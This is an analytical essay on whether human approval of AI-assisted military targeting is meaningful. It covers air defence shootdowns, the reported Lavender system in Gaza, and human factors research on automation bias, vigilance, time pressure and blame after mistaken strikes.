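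Anyone who wants human control because it makes accountability fair faces a more basic difficulty. Both Article 36 and Roff and Moyes list accountability among the components of control. An army could then say that its approvers are in control partly because it punishes them, and that it may punish them because they are in control. Horowitz and Scharre avoid this circularity by treating accountability as something that follows from a person's informed decision. Their order is the right one for judging whether an approver is a scapegoat, because it means establishing what the approver could know and do before deciding who should be held accountable. Roff and Moyes do, however, also want penalties to match the wrongdoing, and want organisations to answer as well as individuals.

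### Crews who defend against aircraft

Most of these proposals were written with future weapons in mind, but Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied weapons that armed forces have used for decades. They catalogued 28 air defence systems operated by at least sixty states, covering close-range guns and missiles such as Phalanx, wider-area systems, and defences against ballistic missiles. For each system, they described the automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Because specification sheets don't list human control, they used two rough indicators of it, the system's response time and the number of targets it can track or engage at once.

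They combined the catalogue with a closer study of four systems whose crews had shot down the wrong aircraft. Three of the systems were used to shoot down airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. The fourth, the Patriot, was used to shoot down friendly aircraft.

Bode and Watts conclude that air defence crews have gone from active control to passive supervision. Naval gunners in the Second World War tracked enemy planes by hand, even after their gunsights began correcting the aim. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles then cut the time for a response, and engineers gave the computer more of the work. The crew now has a "minimal but impossibly complex" job. They have little to do most of the time, but in an emergency they must work out within moments whether the computer's assessment is wrong. Better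 training helps but won't solve the problem, and Bode and Watts describe the crews as unintentionally "set up to fail".

Bode and Watts also argue that this practice has quietly lowered the standard everyone else uses. In 2020 the campaigners at Stop Killer Robots wrote that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions rather than people, and allow an override. Bode and Watts think the override provides much less control than that suggests. They say meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its choice and abort.

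Their evidence is better for showing how control can fail than how often it does. They chose the four cases because something had gone badly wrong, and their two indicators describe the machine, so the indicators would not distinguish a crew that supervises a very fast system well from one that doesn't. Horowitz and Scharre consider the same kind of weapon to be under human control because people decide the rules, switch the weapon on and can switch it off. That is a reasonable description of a ship's gun firing at missiles in open sea. It is much less reassuring if an airliner flies into range, because the people who switched the weapon on did not have that aircraft in mind.

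### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns people on the ground. The journalist Yuval Abraham published it on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call, as *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who, according to The Washington Times (2024), had first-hand involvement.

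According to those officers, the army designed Lavender to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. It scored people from 1 to 100, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account. In the first weeks of the war the army relied on it almost completely, and it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes. Officers had sweeping permission to adopt its lists, and did not have to check thoroughly why the software had chosen a person or to read the raw intelligence behind the choice.

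The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target, one of the six, said in the passage reprinted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and used the time to make sure the target was male. Abraham's sources also said the system was known to err in about 10 per cent of cases. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list so that the army could strike when they were at home at night with their families, according to Democracy Now!'s interview with Abraham. His sources said the army had authorised killing more than 100 civilians in pursuit of one senior Hamas official.

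*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the Israeli military rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools are part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. The military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it said its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

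Both sides agree that the military used AI to help find targets in Gaza. The 37,000 names, the 20 seconds, the 10 per cent and the lack of any duty to check remain allegations. Fortune had not verified them, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, says that nobody can fully verify them unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. The 20-second figure comes from a single officer describing their own habit.

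The two accounts may disagree less than they seem to, because "must" describes a rule and the officer described what people did. An army can require independent examination while its staff spend 20 seconds on each name, which would be a plain case of nominal approval. But the accounts do conflict over whether anyone had to examine the reasons at all.

The error figure covers only whether Lavender had correctly linked a person to an armed group, so it doesn't include relatives or neighbours killed beside a correctly identified fighter. If the rate held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Nobody outside the military can say whether it held, or how many of those people the military attacked. The reported check, confirming that the target was a man, was nearly useless against this kind of error. It might catch a case where the software had marked a woman,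 but it could not show that a man had no connection with Hamas.

If the officers told the truth, the people well above the approver who gave the sweeping permission had more control over these strikes than the approver did. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* makes this point about +972 Magazine's own reporting, emphasising that officials lowered the criteria for killing people in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept. An approver who spent 20 seconds on a name and knew that one in ten was wrong is still to blame for complying.

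### Too many targets

The most common criticism of human approval is that software produces targets faster than people can judge them. On this view, the Lavender officer's 20 seconds were no accident. Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris, argue that such systems are meant to expand the list of targets, not refine it. The commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 wrote in a 2021 book, under a pen name, that a machine could remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, according to the opening of Abraham's article as reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Lavender*. The Conversation notes that in 2023 an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a human review every target was "not feasible at all".

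The "not feasible" claim looks doubtful. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight-hour days could give every name five minutes in under six weeks, and sixty could give every name half an hour in the same time. Half an hour may still be too little to decide whether a man is a fighter, and good analysts are scarce in a war, but a commander who can't staff the checks can shorten the list.

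Defenders of military AI reply that faster decisions can also be more accurate and reduce casualties. A better reply, suggested by Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot example, is that a few seconds can be enough if other people have already done the checking. A drone crew confirming at the last moment that a known target is still alone in a field may need very little time. This reply fails if nobody did the earlier checking. The approver in the strike cell had 20 seconds and no sign that any human had already looked at the vehicle.

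### Not knowing why

An approver with plenty of time may still not know why the software recommended an attack. Article 36 asked in 2013 that operators have information on why a system suggested an object as a target. Modern machine learning makes that information harder to provide. Elke Schwarz explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that people can specify the result they want from a neural network but cannot necessarily understand how the network produces it.

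Critics call human approval nominal in two different situations. In the first, the reasons for a recommendation exist, but nobody makes the approver look at them. This is the allegation about Lavender, where officers reportedly had no duty to examine the raw intelligence. An army could fix this quickly by ordering officers to do so. In the second, no one could give the approver a usable reason because the score comes from thousands of small correlations, so an order from a commander will not fix the problem.

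Arguably, approvers don't need to know the software's reasons if they can check its conclusion. If a second drone shows commuters at the windows, the person in the strike cell doesn't need to know which pixels led to the "hostile" label. Fighter pilots can't inspect the workings of their radar either, but they know from testing and training when it is likely to be wrong.

Visual confirmation works quite well for vehicles but badly for people whom software has picked out from data, because a camera can't show whether a man belongs to Hamas. The only independent check is to go through the intelligence about him, and if the software combined more of it than an analyst can read, the approver has to trust the score or refuse. Even if the approver knows that, say, one name in ten is wrong, they can't tell which. The software's opacity is a good reason to require evidence a human can follow before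 anyone approves such a target, and to drop the names that lack it.

### Judgment shaped by the system it checks

Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that better screens and longer deadlines would be enough. Most discussion of weapons, she says, assumes that technology is a tool that serves people's purposes and that whoever uses it is responsible. She thinks this is a fair picture of a rifle, but that with AI-supported targeting the operator becomes one element in a network of sensors, software and interfaces that influences what the operator notices and what seems sensible to do next. She argues that limits on the operator's thinking, knowledge and time together shrink the room for moral judgment.

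One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, an American army programme to help tank crews find and engage targets at least three times faster than by hand. The software lists "objects of interest" without deciding whether they are hostile, and the crew chooses among them. Officials offered this as proof that humans were in charge. In her view, the software makes much of the choice when it compiles the list. A crew that would once have scanned a village and wondered what was going on there now goes through the items on the screen. Their judgment is supposed to correct the machine, but they are looking at what it selected, at the speed it was built to achieve.

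If this is right, it is a problem for every proposal in the table, since information, time and training all reach the approver through the same arrangement. It also makes blame harder to assign, because an approver who learned from the system what is normal is less at fault for sharing its mistakes.

Schwarz's argument can apply too broadly, though. Maps, radar and a sergeant's briefing also direct a soldier's attention, and we don't usually conclude that the soldier cannot exercise moral judgment. Schwarz needs to show that AI does this to a degree that careful design can't undo, which is partly a question for experiments on how people respond to automated advice. The Lavender allegations don't clearly support her either, because most of what the officers described was people choosing to adopt the lists wholesale, skip the raw intelligence and accept more civilian deaths. Commanders would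 probably welcome the claim that agency was distributed across a network, since it could reduce their responsibility for those choices.

A modest version survives these objections. Approvers should get some of their information from a source that was not used to produce the recommendation, and should sometimes look at the scene before they see the software's assessment.

### "Meaningful" or "mindful"

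Critics have objected to the word "meaningful" from the start. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude" that only seemed to settle the problem. Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always presented the phrase as a way to structure the debate. Roff and Moyes likewise said that "meaningful" simply indicates the need to work out which form of human control is necessary.

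That answer was fair in 2016, when the talks were new, but it is weaker ten years later. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) says that the word "control" still covers everything from a hand on the trigger to an engineer who wrote the targeting code years earlier. He also finds the word too passive, since a state can provide a kill switch and a chain of command without obliging anyone to use them.

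Holland Michel proposes "mindful human control", in which the user must be present, undistracted and deliberate, and must notice when they are too tired or know too little to decide well. The weapon's interface could help through "cognitive forcing", which makes the user think before acting. For example, it might block approval until the user had confirmed through another source that no civilians were near the target. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive, and whether the user had trusted or dismissed the AI without thinking. Holland Michel would apply this to all military AI, including the strike cell, which the Geneva text probably does not cover.

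The word "meaningful" has probably not been the main obstacle to agreement. The December draft in Geneva used "context-appropriate" instead, and Israel, Russia and the United States opposed that too. The law of war also uses words that are no more exact, such as "excessive" and "feasible", and they work because soldiers, lawyers and courts have had decades to argue about cases.

Cognitive forcing is the best part of the proposal because it puts a duty on whoever designs and buys the system.

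The investigators' test is weaker because it begins with the approver's state of mind. The approver who saw a grey rectangle labelled "hostile" may have been fully attentive but had nothing more to examine. Holland Michel says that nobody can rush a mindful act, which implies that 20 seconds was too short. But an inquiry looking for someone to blame could just as easily conclude that the approver's mind had wandered. To prevent this, investigators would have to establish what the approver could have seen and done before asking how attentive the approver was.

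## Human factors evidence on whether approvers exercise real judgment

How attentive an approver can be, and for how long, is partly a question for human factors, the psychological study of people working with machines. A good starting point is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about people who supervise industrial plants.

Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a plant because they think the human operator is inefficient and unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task because, if the computer is used because it decides better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

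"Impossible" is a little strong for an approver's task. A person who makes more mistakes than the software can still catch some of the software's mistakes, provided the two go wrong in different cases. Software that works from heat and outline may mistake a minibus for a troop carrier, while a person who can see the passengers will not. The number of errors approvers catch therefore has to be measured, but it is probably low because people stop paying attention, lose track of what is happening, rely too much on the machine's answer and run out of time.

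### Long quiet shifts

Bainbridge cited experiments going back to 1950 on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people could no longer usefully watch a display on which little changed. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plant operators were traditionally made to write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval form full of boxes to tick is easy to complete just as inattentively.

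The half-hour limit fits air defence crews better than the strike cell. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account of the Patriot missile system by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In 2004 Hawley received a forwarded email in which an American general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

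A steady stream of recommendations keeps the approver in the strike cell busy, but few of them are wrong. Hawley warns of the same complacency that the NTSB described in Uber's safety driver. Software that is usually right is therefore harder to supervise than software that often fails. Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for automation that is too good to keep people alert but not yet good enough to leave alone.

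### Losing the picture

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you well enough to predict what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that and acts on very little information. An analyst who had watched the road since dawn would know that a bus comes along at 7:40, but the approver first sees the minibus when the label appears, with 20 seconds left.

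A bad display can cause the same ignorance in people who have been watching all along. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) discusses the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. Controllers on the warship USS Vincennes believed that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so during combat they had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or on scratch pads. Investigators found nothing wrong with the hardware or the software, but the people who decided to fire had a false picture of what the airliner was doing.

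After a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado in 2003, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but left the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person acted. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only that crews prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found an American F-18, and the missile shot it down.

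Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the shot, which Hawley thought unwarranted. The commanders had required a human decision before launch, as advocates of approval recommend, but the director did not realize that the order amounted to a decision to fire.

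### Following wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the approver accepts the "hostile" label on the minibus. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software did not flag it. If the software correctly marks a military lorry but not the ambulance parked behind it, an approver who relies on flags will not look for the ambulance.

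In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people monitored simple gauges while doing a tracking task. Cummings reports that 39 of the 40 participants committed errors of commission. They almost always followed the computer's wrong instructions, although other indications contradicted those instructions and the participants could have checked.

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes a study closer to weapons. The US Navy, whose research office funded the work, was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight to a newly discovered target, and wanted to know how much the software should help. Cummings and Guerlain gave 70 undergraduates about an hour and a half of training and a quiz, which 64 passed. Those 64 each worked through two scenarios on paper, using a grid that showed which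 missiles could reach which targets and how long the controller had to decide. In one scenario, the grid also ranked the three best missiles for the new target, using circles filled in to different degrees. For half the participants, the top recommendation was wrong because the ranking algorithm could not take into account a piece of intelligence that pointed to a different missile.

Participants decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether or not it was right. The ranking made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but when they had it, they were significantly less accurate if its recommendation was wrong.

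That result is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. The people with bad advice also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, and some might have overlooked it even without a ranking. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their accuracy test does not establish cause and effect. Their experiment also tested the choice of a missile for a target that someone else had already picked, while an approver's harder question is whether to attack the target at all.

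Their explanation of how advice does harm is useful regardless. They draw a decision as a ladder, in which a person climbs one side by noticing a problem, gathering facts and comparing options, then comes down the other side to act. A recommendation lets the person step straight across from the bottom. This saves time, but the person misses information they may need to recognise a bad recommendation. In the strike cell, the vehicle was already labelled, so the approver could skip examining its windows, its route and the traffic around it to work out what it was.

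### Nine thousand aircraft spotters

The largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first practised on five images with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten scored rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the image hid some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features.

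After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A control group got no advice. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed 23 per cent of the answers on which they had advice. They were most likely to switch after hearing from a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing they deferred more to the AI than to the human. With AI advice, the probability of switching was about 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a modest amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it and learn when to doubt it as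 they gain much more knowledge. People who had done better during practice switched slightly less often.

Changing an answer is not the same as automation bias, though, because advice is partly meant to correct mistakes. The main measure counts switches from wrong to right along with switches from right to wrong. The participants also had good reason to take advice from almost anyone who wasn't guessing, because they did little better than chance themselves. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, with no time limit and only two possible answers.

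The 23 per cent is also lower than the rate at which people gave way when the advice contradicted them. If the advice was right about half the time, it would have contradicted a guesser in about half the rounds. If people changed their answers only when contradicted, they gave way in somewhat under half of the disagreements.

### Seconds

A person short of time has little choice but to rely on the machine. When Horowitz and Kahn made their task harder, participants changed their answers about three to four percentage points more often, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The harder rounds gave participants both less time and worse images, so the increase cannot be attributed to time alone.

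According to Cummings, Patriot crews in 2003 had about ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and often wrong. In April 2026 the American advocacy group ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI says people cannot build even minimal awareness in under about three seconds and gain little more after about seven.

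ARI bases these limits on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars take in the traffic around them and on a Canadian report about aids for telling friend from foe. Neither task resembles deciding whether a vehicle on a public road is carrying soldiers or commuters, and how many bystanders are nearby. The strike cell's 20 seconds is four times ARI's minimum. ARI calls the minimum a precondition for oversight and does not claim that it guarantees oversight. But a legal minimum is easily mistaken for a sufficient amount of time, and a commander could cite the statute to argue that the approver had enough.

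### The moral buffer

An approver might have time, clear information and a good reason to refuse, and still not feel that the decision is theirs. Cummings calls this a moral buffer, the psychological distance that a computer interface can put between people and the harm they do.

One of the two parts of her account is distance from the victim. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her summary, 70 per cent refused when the victim was in sight, but only 35 per cent refused when the victim was elsewhere and out of contact. The military writer Dave Grossman similarly claims that soldiers often refuse to kill hand to hand but almost never refuse to fire from far away.

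The other part is distance from the decision, which arises because people tend to treat computers as agents. Airline pilots ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight software. In a study of 29 male computer science students, participants held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Cummings gives the civilian example of APACHE, a hospital tool that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but an overloaded doctor using a tool that is usually right may come to feel that the computer made the decision to end life support.

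Cummings does not test the moral buffer, and her evidence better supports the claim that it distances operators from their victims than the claim that it lets them shift responsibility to the computer. A bomber crew in 1944 was just as far from the people below and had no software to blame. Students who say in an interview that a computer shares the blame may still take as much care as anyone else. Some of her concerns are also fairly minor, such as the cheerful cartoon dog that offers help in a missile-planning program.

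The moral buffer nevertheless complicates the argument about blame. In Elish's moral crumple zone, other people shift blame onto the approver, whereas an approver with a moral buffer has already shifted some of the responsibility onto the machine. Both can be true of the same person. The Lavender officer who felt like a stamp of approval would still have been the named approver if anyone had put those strikes on trial.

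### Does being held to account help?

Supporters of mandatory approval often assume that people take more care over decisions they must answer for. Psychologists had some evidence for this before anyone tested it with machines. In experiments from the 1980s, people who expected to justify their judgments of others were less swayed by what they noticed first, and thought in more complex and self-critical ways.

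In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people fly computerised flight simulations with an automated aid and required them to justify their strategies and results. Cummings reports that people who were more accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall.

This is the best experimental support for the claim that accountable approvers make better decisions, and critics who say that approval only supplies somebody to punish need to address it. If it holds for weapons, telling approvers beforehand that they will have to explain their decisions should save some of the people on the minibus.

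How many it would save depends on the conditions. In the simulator, participants expected before they acted that they would have to justify their strategies, and that expectation helped. Singling out an approver after a bad strike, in a unit that had never asked approvers to explain anything, comes too late for that strike, though it may frighten the next approver. An approver who sees only a grey rectangle on the screen also has hardly any strategy to choose, and accountability cannot make the image clearer.

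Approvers' judgment also depends on what they have to explain. An approver who must account for every refusal and never for an approval will learn to approve, as will one who reports to a commander with a daily quota of strikes. Judging approvers on results encourages them to refuse anything doubtful, including targets that a few more minutes of checking would have settled. The arrangement most likely to reproduce the benefit would ask approvers how they checked the target in a sample of both approvals and refusals, whether or not the strike went wrong. Few people would call that scapegoating, and it would require the army to give approvers enough time to check.

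Cummings adds that people exert less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, and suggests that designers involve as few people as possible in a decision. She suspects that people may treat the computer as another group member to whom they can shift responsibility. This is a guess, but it is at odds with the common instinct to require another signature whenever something goes wrong.

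### What the Army taught Patriot crews

Hawley's history is the fullest account of crews supervising a real weapon. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where its software was more likely to misidentify what it detected. Crews were therefore instructed early on not to use automatic mode.

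In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched on Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for step-by-step human control. The Army was delighted with the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on automatic mode, and says it had no effect. In the following years the Army put less experienced people in the crews, trained them for less time and taught them to trust the system without question. Instructors concentrated on getting soldiers certified for duty, and an Army board later criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Of the 11 engagements Hawley counts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two destroyed friendly aircraft. He says the crews did what their instructors had taught them.

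For years, American law had required a human decision before certain missile defences could fire. The armed forces spoke of "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term. Hawley found that the requirement had little effect on how engineers built such systems or how crews used them, and that officials considered it met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, which suggests that a human-in-the-loop rule can have little practical effect.

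Hawley is not a neutral witness, since events had proved him right about a warning the Army ignored. He also had no comparison group of well-trained crews facing the same false tracks. His account does allow a rough comparison over time. After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. But it did not lengthen their training much, and under its personnel rules it kept reassigning them before they became proficient. In later tests, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

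### What carries over from students to soldiers

The experiments may not show how approvers behave in war. Nobody died if a student in Virginia circled the wrong missile, and a wartime approver has more training and far more reason to be careful. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft with the help of an aid, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public. That isn't convincing, because the public scored little better than chance. A trained observer should know more and have less cause to defer to the aid.

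Expertise does not remove the problem, however. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than those with no aid, but pilots given wrong advice did worse. Georgetown CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Military training can increase deference as well as reduce it, as the Patriot crews' experience shows.

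Wrong advice has pulled students, members of the public and pilots in the same direction, so it probably pulls weapons approvers that way too. But the size of the effect does not carry over. Nobody can use the 39 out of 40 from a laboratory task with gauges, or the 23 per cent from a survey, to calculate how many bad strikes an approver would stop. Armies could find out by testing their own approvers on cases with known answers, and a commander who had never done so would have little basis for calling approval a safeguard.

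### An invented test: a thousand recommendations

Suppose a unit did run such a test. Its software makes 1,000 recommendations, and 100 of them are wrong. The approver rejects 20 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 27 of the 900 right ones. Of the 953 attacks that would go ahead, 80 would hit the wrong target, or 8.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if nobody checked.

In general, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones the approver catches, and *r* the share of right ones the approver refuses. The share of attacks that are wrong after review is

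w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − r)]

Here *w* is 0.1, *c* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.03. If *c* and *r* are equal, the result is *w*, so an approver who cannot tell good recommendations from bad may refuse many attacks without making the remaining ones more accurate. The table compares the original case with some variations, all of them invented.

| Case | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones refused | Right ones refused | Attacks that go ahead | Of those, wrong |
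|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Approver with 20 seconds | 100 | 20 | 27 | 953 | 80 (8.4%) |
| Approver who refuses 47 at random | 100 | 5 | 42 | 953 | 95 (10%) |
| Better software, same approver | 10 | 2 | 30 | 968 | 8 (0.8%) |
| Approver with ten minutes, catching 60 | 100 | 60 | 27 | 913 | 40 (4.4%) |

The approver with 20 seconds is exercising some judgment, because they are nearly seven times as likely to refuse a wrong recommendation as a right one. Their refusals prevent 20 wrong attacks, but 80 others go ahead with a human approval on record. An approver who refused at random could have the same overall refusal rate of 47 in 1,000, so a government that publishes only that rate has not shown that its approvers are exercising judgment.

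The figures also help show what a careful approver would have done. If careful people with the same screen and deadline catch one wrong recommendation in five, missing the minibus is poor evidence of carelessness, unless that error was one of those that are easy to catch.

The case with better software shows why approvers may come under pressure as the technology improves. The approver refuses 32 attacks, and the software is right about 30 of them. A commander who sees those numbers will be inclined to overrule refusals or question the need for an approver, even though the approver prevents two wrong attacks. The case also assumes that the approver catches the same share of errors as before, which is optimistic because errors are now ten times rarer and long success makes people complacent.

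At 20 seconds each, the whole review takes 5.6 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. If the longer reviews caught 60 wrong attacks instead of 20, as assumed in the last row, the unit would spend about 161 extra hours to stop 40 more, or about four hours for each. Whether ten minutes would achieve that depends on whether reviewers have anything to examine.

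### What improves judgment, and the price

Giving approvers more time is the obvious remedy, but it requires more staff, as the example shows, and some targets will drive away while the approver looks. Armies can limit that loss by reserving longer reviews for stationary or doubtful targets. Incoming missiles leave no time for a longer review. Despite his doubts, Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot, and he warns that crews who distrust the machine too much can also fail.

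Designers can also withhold the recommendation and show only the facts. Cummings and Guerlain chose this for the next Tomahawk prototype. The software would search the missiles and show which ones could reach the target, a tedious task that people do badly, and the controller would choose among them without a ranking. The pilot experiment led to a similar recommendation, that a decision aid should present information without advice unless it is perfectly reliable. This approach makes decisions slower and loses the benefit of the advice when it would have been right.

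A milder version, which would also address some of Schwarz's concern, is to show the software's recommendation only after approvers have made their own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn's participants worked in this order and still deferred to the software in a good share of disagreements. Because no participants saw the advice first, the experiment does not show how much the order helped. It probably does help, but not when approvers have no idea what they are looking at.

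*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research across several fields, warns that detailed explanations of software's reasoning can overload people and so push them back towards accepting its answer. An approver with 20 seconds to decide would struggle to read a paragraph. A short statement of which sensor the label came from, and how often that sensor is wrong at that range, might help more.

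The cost of training is easy to underestimate. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise on the job. Hawley wants crews to work through hard cases and stay in post long enough to become expert, which means changing how an army moves people between posts. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. It also isn't certain that training cures automation bias. Cummings cites guidance from the American aviation authorities in support of the idea and the 1999 gauge experiment against it.

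A unit could also mix in false recommendations to keep approvers alert and to measure how many they catch. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Some distrust would help in a strike cell, but too much would lead approvers to refuse good recommendations. The unit would also need to be very sure that a planted target could never reach a launcher.

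Moving the decision up the chain of command adds a second opinion but delays the response. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews launched nothing more in that campaign, so there were no more mistaken launches. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask the Air Force first, and that the units were lucky no more of them came.

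## Who is blamed after a mistaken strike

After a Patriot battery shot down the American F-18 in 2003, an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director, who had not meant to order a launch. Critics of mandatory human approval expect blame to usually fall on the operator in this way. Experiments on whom ordinary people blame when a person and a machine fail together give these critics some support, but the record of whom armies punish after real strikes gives them much less.

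### Feeling responsible for a crash

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flight videos. When something went wrong, a sound signalled them to take over, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared. They had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable, depending on the group, and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In nine of the flights the selectable actions included a correct one, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

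Participants then rated how responsible they were on a seven-point scale. Those with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about what was going on. Responsibility ratings did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six options.

The approver in the strike cell resembles the group with one option, because the software recommends one attack and the approver can accept or refuse it. But in the experiment, refusing could not save the drone, and participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Refusing to attack the minibus would have saved the passengers. The approver may therefore feel more responsible than the one-option group did, at least if the unit treats refusal as normal.

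The result of the tenth flight is more worrying because people with several useless options felt more responsible for the crash than people with one, although nobody could have prevented it. A designer could apparently make an approver feel responsible by adding choices that change nothing. Faas and colleagues call these pseudo-choices and think oversight based on them should not satisfy the law.

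The experiment measured how responsible overseers felt during a task in which nobody could be hurt. It did not measure how much other people would blame them, and someone who feels little responsibility can still receive all the blame.

### Blaming a driver and a car

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans recruited online to judge stories about cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch the first and correct mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story both drivers make an error. The main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, the second driver fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies. In the first study, 786 people rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. The two ratings hardly differed, so the table combines them.

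| Who drives and who monitors | Blame on the human | Blame on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives, human monitors | 74 for each | No machine |
| Machine drives, human monitors | 73 | 57 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drives, machine monitors | No human | 68 and 69 |

The human gets more blame than the machine, as Elish would predict. But human monitors receive almost the same blame whether they watch a machine or another human. The machine's blame falls by ten to fifteen points when a human shares the driving. A second study found a similar drop, from a blame score of 76 for a fully autonomous car that killed someone to 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it.

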